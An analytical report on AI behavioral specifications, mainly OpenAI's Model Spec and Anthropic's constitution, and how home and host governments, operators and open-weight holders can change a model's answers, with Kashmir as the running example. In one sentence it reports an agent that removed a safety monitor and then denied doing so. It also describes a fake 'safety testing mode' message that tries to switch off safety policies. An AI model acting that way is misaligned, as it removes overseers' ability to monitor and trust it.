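# Whose behavioral specification governs an AI model licensed across borders

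## What a behavioral specification is and who can change a model's behavior

A behavioral specification is a document in which the developer of an AI model sets out how it intends the model to behave, including which requests the model should refuse. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, but that little independent guidance exists on how to write them. Most countries rely on frontier models from abroad, so a foreign company has decided how the model should answer the people who live there. Both the home government (of the country where the developer is based) and the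 host government (of the country where people use the model) have a stake in that decision.

A model licensed across borders is bound to be asked which country Kashmir belongs to. India and Pakistan both claim the region, and each administers part of it. A student in Delhi and a student in Lahore might ask the same American chatbot. It could explain both claims to both students, give each student the official position of their own government, or decline to answer. Somebody has to choose among these responses, and several parties can do so at different points between the model's training and its answer appearing on the screen.

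### The parts that someone can change

Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training starts with a long stage in which the model learns to predict text. In the next stage, called post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves in conversation, such as what it agrees to do, what it declines, and what tone it takes. Developers put their behavioral specifications into effect mostly during post-training. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behavior of an already trained model. Parties other than the original developer can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights or access to a service that offers fine-tuning.

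A system message is text that a model's operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to steer the answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can rewrite it in an afternoon and use a different one for each country. (OpenAI uses the term more narrowly, for messages that OpenAI itself adds.) An output filter is separate software that checks the model's answer and can block or replace it before the user reads it. A refusal is an answer in which the model openly declines the request. A blocked answer and a refusal can look the same to the student, even though the model wrote a full answer before the filter blocked it.

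A published specification covers only some of what determines a product's behavior. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI stresses that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which has other layers such as monitoring and policy enforcement. The model also doesn't always match the Spec. Training may lag behind a change in the text, and OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior. Training may also accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the Spec, and it can never cover every situation. A model can even produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then do something else in a new setting. Readers can therefore learn from the Spec what OpenAI wants, but they still have to test the model to find out whether it complies.

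Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its behavioral specification, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI also collects feedback from the public. Its legal and global affairs staff give input, so governments' wishes presumably reach the drafters, but no government has a vote in the process as the company describes it.

### The chain of command

Much of the Model Spec depends on a ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, that determines whose instruction a model follows when instructions conflict. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority in the version dated October 27, 2025, and has kept all five since. One level is "developer", by which OpenAI means a customer who builds an application on top of its models. Below, this report uses "application developer" for that customer, to distinguish it from the company that trained the model.

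| Level | Who can issue instructions at this level | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and the detailed policies it contains | Nobody within a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its detailed policies or a system message | OpenAI, through a system message |
| Developer | Application developers; OpenAI, through defaults in the Spec | OpenAI, from a higher level; application developers, for the defaults |
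| User | The person using the application; OpenAI, through defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and application developers; users too, for the defaults, if they ask explicitly |
| Guideline | OpenAI, through weak defaults in the Spec | All of the above, even by implication |

Root rules bind even OpenAI's own messages. They come only from the Spec, so a system message cannot add or suspend one. In OpenAI's example, a system message announces a special "safety testing mode" and orders the model to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse a forbidden request. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. The system level exists so that OpenAI can vary some rules by product or by type of user, for instance by age. Below that, application developers get broad latitude because OpenAI reasons that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive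 in an open market. That reasoning looks weaker where a government imposes the same restriction on every competitor.

In each conversation, the model should collect all the instructions that might apply, from the Spec and from the messages. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that looks like a mistake. It follows the rest. Quoted text, files, web pages and tool outputs have no authority unless an instruction with authority grants them some. So if a ministry's decree about Kashmir turned up in a search result, the model should treat it as information about the ministry's position, not as an order.

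The Spec therefore has no authority level for governments. A government that becomes a customer has an application developer's authority, but only within its own application. Otherwise, the Spec accounts for law through its section "Comply with applicable laws", which is at the system level in the October 2025 text. OpenAI noted in *Introducing the Model Spec*, published with the first version in May 2024, that legality can depend on the jurisdictions of both the developer and the user.

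The placement at the system level has a practical consequence. OpenAI can adjust how its models comply from one country to the next, and neither an application developer nor a user can undo the adjustment. It also means that a host government which wants a different answer about Kashmir has to put its demand to a company, since it has no way to instruct the model directly. (OpenAI has set limits on what it will concede, in the form of red-line principles and of conditions on its legal-compliance exception, the clause that lets local law change behavior which localization may not otherwise change.)

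The rule that shapes the Kashmir answer has much lower authority, as a user-level default. Under the heading "Assume an objective point of view", OpenAI wants the model to describe the significant views on a contested topic fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and allot space according to how much acceptance and evidence each one has. An application developer or a user can switch this default off, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI justified the choice in March 2026 by saying that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity are anchors for trust and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

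### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI replaced the text on October 29, 2026. The new version is the eighth since 2024 and groups the guidance under five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care over its work and those it affects. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and meet situations their instructions do not address, so they need to understand what people intend and value.

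The updated Model Spec changes little about who outranks whom. According to the side-by-side comparison in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article, the chain of command no longer has its own chapter and now sits under faithfulness to human intent, with the same five levels. The division of responsibilities is also familiar. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, application developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, went through the changes line by line and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. Mowshowitz did notice that OpenAI's stated purpose for root rules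 now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of applicable law. For a model that operates under many legal systems, the reference to applicable law raises the question of whose law applies.

Under a new root-level rule on human oversight, the model, which the text now calls "GPT" instead of "the assistant", must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not conceal relevant information from them. 日本時事新聞 reports that under this rule the model's own judgment does not take precedence over the legitimate decisions of those responsible for governing it. Those responsible are presumably OpenAI and the people it authorizes. The rule seems unlikely to give standing to a ministry in Delhi or Islamabad, although two governments could interpret "legitimate" differently.

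The more useful change for the Kashmir question is a new section on context, which covers past conversations, stored memories, files and similar material. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, points out that preferences the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. OpenAI has also kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. A user may ask for a particular perspective, but as Newsroom America notes, the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks the user wants to hear. So a student who writes in Urdu from Lahore should not get the Pakistani position just because the model guesses the student's nationality. Without this rule, a single model could start giving users different national positions without anyone having instructed it to.

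OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) sets that admission beside the company's disclosure, a week earlier, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A territorial dispute between two nuclear powers is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new worked examples fail to teach the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in such cases, because their answers were never in doubt.

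### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, by contrast, says in the Claude constitution it published in January 2026 that it generally favors cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules. But it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, and it distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude should heed: Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and the users. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles, which he describes as rules of action. He thinks the October revision widened the gap, because OpenAI removed or trimmed passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity.

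Anthropic's constitution gives law a less binding role than OpenAI's text does. It lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among many considerations that Claude should weigh when a request might do harm. Its guidance on governments is mostly about the abuse of power, and it says Claude should refuse to help anyone, expressly including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic asks Claude to be balanced and use neutral terminology on contested political topics by default, but lets the businesses that deploy Claude adjust this. Claude and GPT should therefore ordinarily give the student in Delhi much the same answer about Kashmir.

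The two approaches diverge when someone powerful puts pressure on the model. Under OpenAI's scheme, one can look up an instruction's rank, while Anthropic's depends more on how the model judges the request and the party behind it. OpenAI argues against relying too much on such judgment, because more intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make where people disagree about values, and because people could not debate where the boundaries should lie if the only rule were "be helpful and safe". This argument seems strong where nations are concerned, since the Indian government can object to a written rule about disputed territory far more easily than to a disposition. But rules do not cover every case. OpenAI itself doubts that everything important about model behavior will always be reducible to explicit rules, and its October revision relies more on judgment than the text it replaced,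 so the two companies probably differ in degree.

### Four ways a model crosses a border

How much any of this binds depends on how the model reaches the country. People may use the developer's own consumer app. A local company may build a product that uses the developer's API, an interface for sending requests to the model and receiving its answers. The model may run on computers inside the host country under a contract with the developer. Or the developer may release an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

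| Form of supply | Weights | System message | Filters | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer |
| Developer interface | Model developer | Model developer; the application developer adds instructions that rank below it | Model developer, and the application developer for its own product | Model developer, though application developers can often stay on an older version for a while |
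| Hosting inside the country | Model developer or its hosting partner, depending on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract; a local operator can usually add its own | Model developer supplies them, and the operator may decide when to install them |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever downloads them | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model; the original developer cannot alter or recall copies |

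The Model Spec applies to the models behind OpenAI's own products, including its developer interface. An application developer using that interface has less control than it might think, because OpenAI can insert system messages that the developer may not know about. Hosting a model inside a country does not by itself give that country control over the model's behavior. If a data center outside Mumbai runs weights that only the model developer's engineers can change, India has jurisdiction over the building but little say over the answers, and any further control depends on the contract.

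Whoever runs a model with downloadable weights can take the top place in its chain of command. The software around a model labels each message by its source, such as system, developer or user, and the model has learned in post-training to rank messages by these labels. OpenAI controls the software on its own computers, so only OpenAI can send system-level messages there. If a ministry downloads an open-weight model that has learned a similar ranking, the ministry controls the software and can give its own messages the highest-ranking label. It can also fine-tune the model, as builders of adapted open-weight models do, until little is left of the original rules.

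### The Kashmir question, layer by layer

Suppose the student in Delhi asks ChatGPT about Kashmir and gives no other instructions. If post-training worked, the model has learned the objectivity default and gives the student both countries' claims and some history. The student can then ask for the best case for India's claim alone. The model should oblige because this is an explicit request for a perspective. It would do the same for Pakistan's claim if the student in Lahore asked.

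Suppose India passed a law requiring chatbots to present all of Kashmir as Indian. The law itself would not change the model. OpenAI would have to decide whether the law applies to it and whether it can comply within its own commitments, and could then write a system message for users in India. Those users could not override the message, but the student in Lahore, using the same weights, would still read both claims. Without such a law, writing that message would break OpenAI's promise never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

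A textbook publisher in Lahore that builds a study app on the developer interface can change what the model teaches without any law. It can instruct the model to teach Pakistan's official position on Kashmir, and the instruction stands because objectivity is only a user-level default. If a pupil asks for India's side, the publisher's instruction outranks the pupil's request, but the model should not hide the conflict. In OpenAI's example, a developer permits only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. By the same logic, the pupil should at least learn that the app will not present the Indian case, unless the publisher has marked its instructions as confidential. The publisher could not have the model write messages designed to turn a particular group, such as young voters in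 Punjab, against their government's Kashmir policy, because a root-level rule bans targeted political manipulation.

A filter acts on answers after the model has written them. The publisher, or a company that hosts the model in Pakistan, could run a program that deletes any answer containing the words "Indian-administered Kashmir". The model would still write such answers, but users would not see them. If the Pakistani government instead ran a downloaded model on its own machines, it could write the system message, set the filter and retrain the weights. The original developer would have no technical way to reverse these changes and might never find out about them.

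## What developers let a country change

A government that asks for a local version of a foreign model might want it to speak the national language well and be polite by local standards, to obey national law, or to give the government's own account of history, borders and politics. The word "localization" (changing a model's language, content or rules for one country) covers all three, even though hardly anyone objects to a chatbot that writes good Estonian and plenty of people would object to one that teaches a ministry's view of the last war.

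OpenAI set out its localization policy in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a post published on February 6, 2026. The company reports that governments keep asking for AI they can build together with OpenAI, "not just systems translated into their language". How far OpenAI will accommodate these requests depends on the post and on the Model Spec, which are not quite consistent with each other.

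### Language and manner

OpenAI is most flexible about language and manner. Localization may affect language or tone, and students in a pilot in Estonia get a version of ChatGPT that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tries to keep as many rules as it can at guideline level, the weakest, where a hint in the conversation is enough to override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted it to swear.

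OpenAI also wants its models to treat unfamiliar institutions with respect without hiding criticism of them. One example is the jirga, a traditional council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The model should explain why communities value the jirga and mention the criticism that some of its rulings fall short of human rights standards, but it should not declare that modern courts ought to replace it. On a moral question such as euthanasia, the model should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should say outright that slavery and genocide are wrong.

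However, a change in manner can quickly become a change in substance. A history curriculum determines which wars pupils study and whose suffering is covered. A chatbot that follows the curriculum will pass those choices on, even if every sentence it writes is true. In the February post, OpenAI promises that localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", but it gives no test for when a curriculum does that.

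The October 2026 revision raises a similar difficulty. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms. That might mean using a more formal register in Japan, or never criticizing the king in some monarchies, even where no law forbids it. The objectivity default should stop the model from omitting a king's failings. But if the model omitted them to follow a norm, OpenAI's promise to tell the user about omissions would not apply, because it covers only omissions that a law requires.

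### The legal-compliance exception

The Spec's "Red-line principles" section starts with three commitments, the red lines proper, that OpenAI says it will uphold across all deployments. It then lists three more that apply only to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. One of these is that localization should never override any principle above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

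Each principle's authority level determines whether the limit protects it. "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie" are both at user level, which is above guideline level, so localization can't change them in ChatGPT unless a law is involved. Users can still turn off objectivity for themselves, but OpenAI may not limit every student in Lahore to the Pakistani case on Kashmir to please Pakistan. OpenAI adds that in ChatGPT the model must not let "third-party customization" introduce biases or omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions. The company probably had custom chatbots in mind, but a ministry's requests also fit the description.

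"No topic is off limits", by contrast, is only a guideline, so the limit on localization doesn't cover it. OpenAI illustrates the guideline with a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre in Beijing and mention that China censors discussion of them. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model refuses, or if it talks about the square's cultural heritage and skips the killings. Read literally, the localization clause would let OpenAI have ChatGPT decline questions about a massacre when used in some country, even if no law there requires that.

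OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this, and other passages count against it. A root-level section warns against censoring topics in ways that, at scale, could exclude viewpoints from public life. Deflection would also break "Do not lie", which forbids withholding information that would materially change what the user understands. An open refusal deceives nobody, so if a country without a relevant law pressed OpenAI, the textual case for refusing openly would be stronger than the case for a misleading answer.

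In its February post, OpenAI says that localization will not override the Spec's "binding rules" and names objectivity as one of them, with no exception for law. (In March, OpenAI called objectivity a default and kept the term "hard rules" for the root and system levels, so "binding" must mean binding on OpenAI when it localizes.) But the next commitment implies an exception. If a law makes ChatGPT omit content, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing the content. It will also identify anything it has added. Removing facts from an answer changes their balance, so the two commitments conflict if taken literally. The sensible interpretation is that localization won't change the balance of facts unless a law requires the change and ChatGPT tells the user about it.

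The wording of the Spec's red-line section seems not to have changed. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced the December 2025 version, and the change it described was a set of principles for users aged 13 to 17. CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, carries what appears to be a copy of that version, with the red-line section worded as it was in October. Mowshowitz found the red-line principles unchanged in October 2026.

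| Text | Limit on localization in consumer products | Exception for law | What users learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec, October 2025 | It overrides nothing above guideline level | Yes, in the same sentence | "Further transparency" about significant changes, including those due to local law |
| Spec, December 2025 (copy on CSDN) | Same | Same | Same |
| Localization post, February 2026 | It overrides no "binding rules" and leaves the substance and balance of facts alone | Only by implication | A notice in each affected response, with the type of content removed and the reason; a label on additions |
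| Spec, October 2026 (Mowshowitz's comparison) | Presumably the same as in 2025 | Presumably the same | Presumably the same |

If so, the promise of a notice in each response is not in the red-line section of the Spec and rests on the February post, which makes it less secure. OpenAI publishes the Spec in dated versions with a log of changes, so outsiders such as Mowshowitz can compare them line by line. They are much less likely to notice if a company lets a policy in an old post lapse.

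The December version also shows how OpenAI might apply rules for one country. According to the copy on CSDN, OpenAI's system can flag a single conversation to apply the under-18 principles. A similar flag could apply national rules to users in Turkey, for example, without a separate model.

### A government's preferred view, and the civil servant who gets it

A government that wants ChatGPT to present the government's own view of the facts needs a law, but it may not need one for a version made for it. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on such a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. A civil servant using a product like that can rely on fewer of OpenAI's commitments than when using the ordinary app at home.

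| Commitment | ChatGPT for consumers | Version for a government or other organization |
|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction | Applies | Applies |
| No targeted or scaled manipulation or exclusion, and no eroding of participation in civic processes | Applies | Applies |
| Privacy in people's interactions with AI | Applies | Applies |
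| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Applies | OpenAI encourages it |
| Openness about the important rules behind the model's behavior | Applies | OpenAI encourages it |
| Localization overrides nothing above guideline level, except for legal compliance | Applies | OpenAI encourages it |
| A notice of each omission or addition due to law | Applies | No promise |

OpenAI says it encourages, but does not require, customers of its developer interface and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer commitments, because the commitments may not make sense in every case. A version that OpenAI fine-tunes for a ministry is first-party in the sense that OpenAI makes it, but the commitments are for products that go directly to consumers, and this one does not. The same may be true of the ChatGPT Edu service that Estonian students use, since it is a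 product for schools and universities.

Suppose the civil servant asks about an island that a neighboring state also claims. The version may give only the government's position, without disclosing that it has left anything out. It also may not disclose which model it runs on. In one of OpenAI's examples, an application developer tells the model to call itself Fred and to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the model should comply with the developer, because an explicit developer instruction overrides the rule "Do not lie." OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, and the company may act against an account that breaks them, but in this case the account would belong to a government.

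OpenAI responds that anyone can get a transparent experience from its consumer products. Albergotti reports that the global version of ChatGPT will stay available in the UAE, so the civil servant could check an answer there. That helps someone who already suspects the answer is slanted and whose employer permits the global version at work. People who draft memos with the government's version all day have little reason to check each answer against the global one.

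There is a case for the weaker commitments, but it depends on who the users are. A ministry is entitled to a drafting assistant that follows its policy, just as it is entitled to lawyers who argue its side. A diplomat preparing a brief on the island doesn't need the neighbor's case in every paragraph. But if the same version spreads to schools, clinics and public help desks, its users are citizens who haven't agreed to adopt the government's position.

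In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic lets a business that deploys Claude restrict what the model will help with, but keeps a few protections for users that the business cannot remove. One is that Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. A ministry that deployed Claude would have the same standing as such a business, so its staff should at least know when Claude refuses a request. But the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some models it trains for specialized uses don't fully fit it, which might well include a government version.

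### Four hard cases

Albergotti illustrates OpenAI's plans for the ordinary ChatGPT with a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ content. A user there who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the country's law. This would keep the disclosure promise, but the law bans promotion, and the user only asked a question. Someone at OpenAI has to decide whether a history of gay rights counts as promotion, and a cautious lawyer will tend to block too much. The Spec's fairness rule has root-level authority, but it doesn't help here because it prohibits discrimination on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required".

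Other commitments do limit what this law could achieve. OpenAI attached no legal exception to its promise of safety-critical information, so ChatGPT should still explain how to prevent HIV infection, or where a gay teenager in crisis can find help, even if a censor calls that promotion. If the law also obliged OpenAI to report everyone who asks about the subject, it would run into the red line on persecution and mass surveillance. A root-level rule separately bars the model from acting as an enforcer of laws on its own account. (OpenAI does monitor for misuse and may refer a case to the police after human review, but it reserves this for imminent threats of serious physical harm and other severe risks to public safety.)

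Several European countries ban Holocaust denial, and complying with such a ban would add little to what the Spec already requires. OpenAI wants the model to follow the evidence on factual questions and warns against false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. The law matters only when a user explicitly asks for an argument in favor of denial. OpenAI generally wants its models to argue any position on request. In its example, the model argues that Stalin was a good leader while noting the millions of deaths. The Spec's section on hateful content presumably rules out most requests for Holocaust denial anyway. The law might still deprive some users of something useful, such as a teacher who wants a sample argument for pupils to critique or a novelist writing a character who is a denier, and the notice would tell them why.

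Many people who would hate a law against talking about gay people would welcome one against lying about genocide. OpenAI has promised the same deference to both in its exception for legal compliance, which includes no test of whether a law is just, who passed it, or whether a court could strike it down. OpenAI could hardly add such a test without judging legislatures around the world, which is uncomfortable for an American company.

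A law that requires a single account of a border is harder to handle, because it can force the model to assert something as well as omit something. If India required chatbots to present all of Kashmir as Indian, ChatGPT could comply truthfully by telling the student in Delhi that under Indian law the whole region belongs to India, and that the same law requires it to omit other territorial claims. The student would still learn that other claims exist. But a stricter law could require ChatGPT to state in its own voice that nobody disputes the border. That would be a lie, and "Do not lie" is a user-level principle, so the legal exception applies to that principle too. OpenAI could keep its February promise by labeling the sentence as a legally required addition, but the student would still read a falsehood. OpenAI treats omissions and additions alike as long as users can see them. There is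 good reason to be stricter about additions, because a false one misinforms people instead of only leaving them uninformed.

Suppose the law forbids any notice of censorship. The Spec promises only "further transparency", which OpenAI could arguably satisfy with a general statement on its American website. The February promise of a notice in each response has no exception, so to keep it OpenAI would have to break the law or withdraw ChatGPT from the country. It could withdraw ChatGPT and still supply the government's version, for which it never promised notices. That would keep the literal terms of every promise but leave the country's people with the product that protects them least.

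Users could not rely on the model's own honesty to learn about a country's banned topics. When a user probes for secrets, OpenAI ranks a good answer best, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and finally revealing confidential information. In its example, a system message bans the word "delve" and declares the ban strictly confidential, and a user who keeps asking eventually gets a false "NO". If OpenAI marked a country's list of banned topics as confidential in the same way, a model that followed the Spec perfectly would deny that the list existed. Users will see notices only if OpenAI builds them in, and outsiders will have to test whether they appear.

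### Does the exception swallow the rule?

One can argue from these cases that the exception leaves nothing of the rule:

1. In ChatGPT, localization may not override objectivity or any other principle above guideline level, except to comply with law.
2. The exception applies to any law, whatever its content.
3. A government can pass a law on any subject it cares about.
4. So a government that wants the balance of facts changed can get this by legislating.
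5. The rule therefore restrains only governments that haven't bothered to legislate.

Premise 1 is a close paraphrase, and OpenAI's wording slightly strengthens the argument, because a change can "relate to" legal compliance without any law strictly requiring it, as a precaution against a possible fine would. Premise 3 is true of rulers who control their parliament and courts, but much less true where a constitutional court can annul the law or an opposition can delay it. Legislating has a drawback even for an autocrat. Unlike a private request to a company, which leaves no public trace, a statute usually has a text and a date that journalists and foreign governments can quote.

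The red lines matter for premise 2. In that section, OpenAI attached the legal exception only to the limit on localization, so it would not defer to a law that required help with persecution or mass surveillance, turned the model into a tool of "targeted or scaled" manipulation, or eroded participation in civic processes. A ban on mentioning an opposition candidate should fail on that last ground. But these phrases are broad, and OpenAI interprets them. It could easily count a rule that every chatbot must teach the official history of a civil war as manipulation at scale, in which case a great many laws would cross the red line, but very few would if it decided otherwise. The new root-level emphasis on applicable law that Mowshowitz noticed may push OpenAI toward deference.

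One can accept step 4 and still reply that disclosure makes it matter less than it seems to. A government that legislates gets an omission that the user knows about, which is far less useful to a propagandist than one the user never suspects. If ChatGPT tells a student that some territorial claims were left out of the answer because of Indian law, the student has a reason to look elsewhere. This reply seems right, and it's OpenAI's best defense, but it fails when a law forbids such notices, and it doesn't apply to government versions at all.

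Whether users see a notice that something was left out also depends on how OpenAI makes the change. Albergotti points out that Facebook, Google and Apple have long used automated filters and human moderators to remove content to satisfy local law. A filter can attach a notice when it deletes a passage. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets through post-training, which changes what the model writes in the first place. If a model has learned not to bring up a subject, there is no deletion to trigger a notice, so the model would have to learn separately to produce one. Because a model's answers vary, it might still include the notice in one answer and omit it in another.

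The argument therefore succeeds against OpenAI's claim that localization cannot change the balance of facts, since a law can change it, but it doesn't show that the rule has no effect. In the consumer product, the rule still blocks changes that a government requests without a law requiring them, and it prevents secret changes as long as OpenAI keeps its February promise when doing so becomes expensive. OpenAI has reasons both to keep the promise and to break it. One of the Spec's three goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. A fine in the host country is a legal harm, while Albergotti considers bad press the immediate risk when companies like OpenAI censor content. OpenAI could reduce the temptation to break the promise by narrowing the clause, for instance to changes that a published law strictly requires, and by moving the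 promise of a notice into the Spec.

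## Versions negotiated with governments

A government that wants a foreign model to behave differently can negotiate a contract with the developer for a version that does, instead of passing a law. OpenAI's localization rules leave little room for this in the ordinary ChatGPT, where only a law can change the balance of facts, but much more in a version for a ministry or a school system.

A parliament can fine a company for an illegal answer, but a government with enough to offer can also use a contract to get work that a statute can't easily compel, such as months of engineering on a dialect or on a better way to teach fractions. Unlike a statute, which applies to every developer that serves the country, a contract binds only those that sign it and may stay secret. It also gives the developer some freedom, since the developer can strike out a clause it dislikes and keep the rest of the deal.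 Under a law, the developer's main choices are to comply, go to court or leave.

### What each side has to offer

The most obvious thing a government can offer is money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion, according to Albergotti. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were discussing taking part in a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE can also offer power and building sites. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists abundant energy, rapid construction and close links to markets in the Middle East and the Global South as the country's main attractions for American AI companies.

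Poorer or smaller countries have to offer something else. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of Iceland, which traded high-quality Icelandic-language data for access. Estonia could offer a whole school system as a place to try the product and study its effects.

Competition between suppliers strengthens the bargaining position of any government, large or small. If one developer refuses a change, the government can ask whether another will make it. When OpenAI began courting governments in 2025, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* described the company's willingness to customize ChatGPT as important to countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

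The developer has a model that most governments couldn't build themselves. It also supplies the updates, without which a national version soon falls behind the model everyone else uses. The developer can refuse a request or withdraw. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that OpenAI unilaterally shelved its data-center project in Britain.

Sometimes the developer provides the money. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced in May 2026 that OpenAI would commit more than S$300 million to a partnership that includes an applied AI lab. So a government's leverage over model behavior depends less on the size of a deal than on what the developer would lose by refusing one clause. None of the published accounts of the deals below mentions a request about behavior that the developer refused. Perhaps no government made an unacceptable request, or perhaps both sides prefer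 to keep refusals private.

### Do the programs behind these deals set conditions on values?

OpenAI (2025) created a program for such bargains, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025 as part of its data center project, Stargate. The company offered to help governments build data centers at home, provide their citizens with a customized ChatGPT and set up a national start-up fund with them. Partner countries would also invest in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI first aimed for ten projects, and Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 under way by June 2026. About half involved Stargate, while six were only about education. Terms vary widely. Malta's May 2026 deal, for example, gives citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the ordinary product.

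OpenAI described the program as a way to spread "democratic AI". Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they work with and direct AI, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The announcement includes no test that a country has to pass, although the description sounds like a condition of entry. The first partner was the UAE, which the American organization Freedom House rates as "not free". Meinhardt and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. That might happen if officials get used to a model that gives them both sides of an argument, but it seems much less likely if the government asks for a version that gives only its own side.

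OpenAI says its red-line principles cover deployments under the program, so an unelected government can join but may not use the model for persecution or mass surveillance. A government can still negotiate over a wide range of behavior between those limits and the objectivity OpenAI promises consumers. When Axios asked about customization at the launch, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said only that the deals would not follow a single pattern and that the company wanted to protect individual freedoms.

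The American government supports some of these deals through the American AI Exports Program. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, explains how the Department of Commerce designed it. Companies form consortia and assemble packages of hardware, cloud services, models and applications. If the department approves a package, the consortium can get diplomatic help and perhaps priority access to export credit, loan guarantees and development finance. OpenAI is one of the program's anchor partners and now calls it the American SI Exports Program.

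The program's main condition is that the technology be American. Chavez describes no condition on what a model may say. Under the White House's idea of sovereignty, a partner country decides how to configure the systems and which rules govern their use, while the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control. The US government seems willing to let the buyer decide what opinions a chatbot expresses. Chavez was writing before the department had invited proposals, so the final terms may be stricter.

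Chavez complains that this offer omits what many governments want most. It does not guarantee uninterrupted access or a right to keep operating if American policy changes, and it does not specify whether a partner may add Chinese models. Companies that commented on the program raised concerns about control over models, data and computing power.

Governments can attach binding terms when they care enough about an issue. When Microsoft (2024) announced a $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42, it gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments in a binding agreement. The agreement covered secure, trusted and responsible development, which mostly concerns how the companies handle the technology, so they could keep the promise in full and still supply a chatbot that never criticizes a ruler.

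### The Emirati version

G42 was also OpenAI's partner on the most contentious negotiated version. On February 6, 2026, the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Albergotti reported that the two companies were building a version of ChatGPT tuned for the UAE. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. People familiar with the project expected it to speak the local Arabic dialect fluently and perhaps to restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would present a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

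That last claim comes from one unnamed person and describes what the UAE hopes for, which may be more than OpenAI agreed to. But OpenAI's weaker commitments for government versions don't clearly rule it out. The global version of ChatGPT will stay available in the country, with restrictions where Emirati law requires them.

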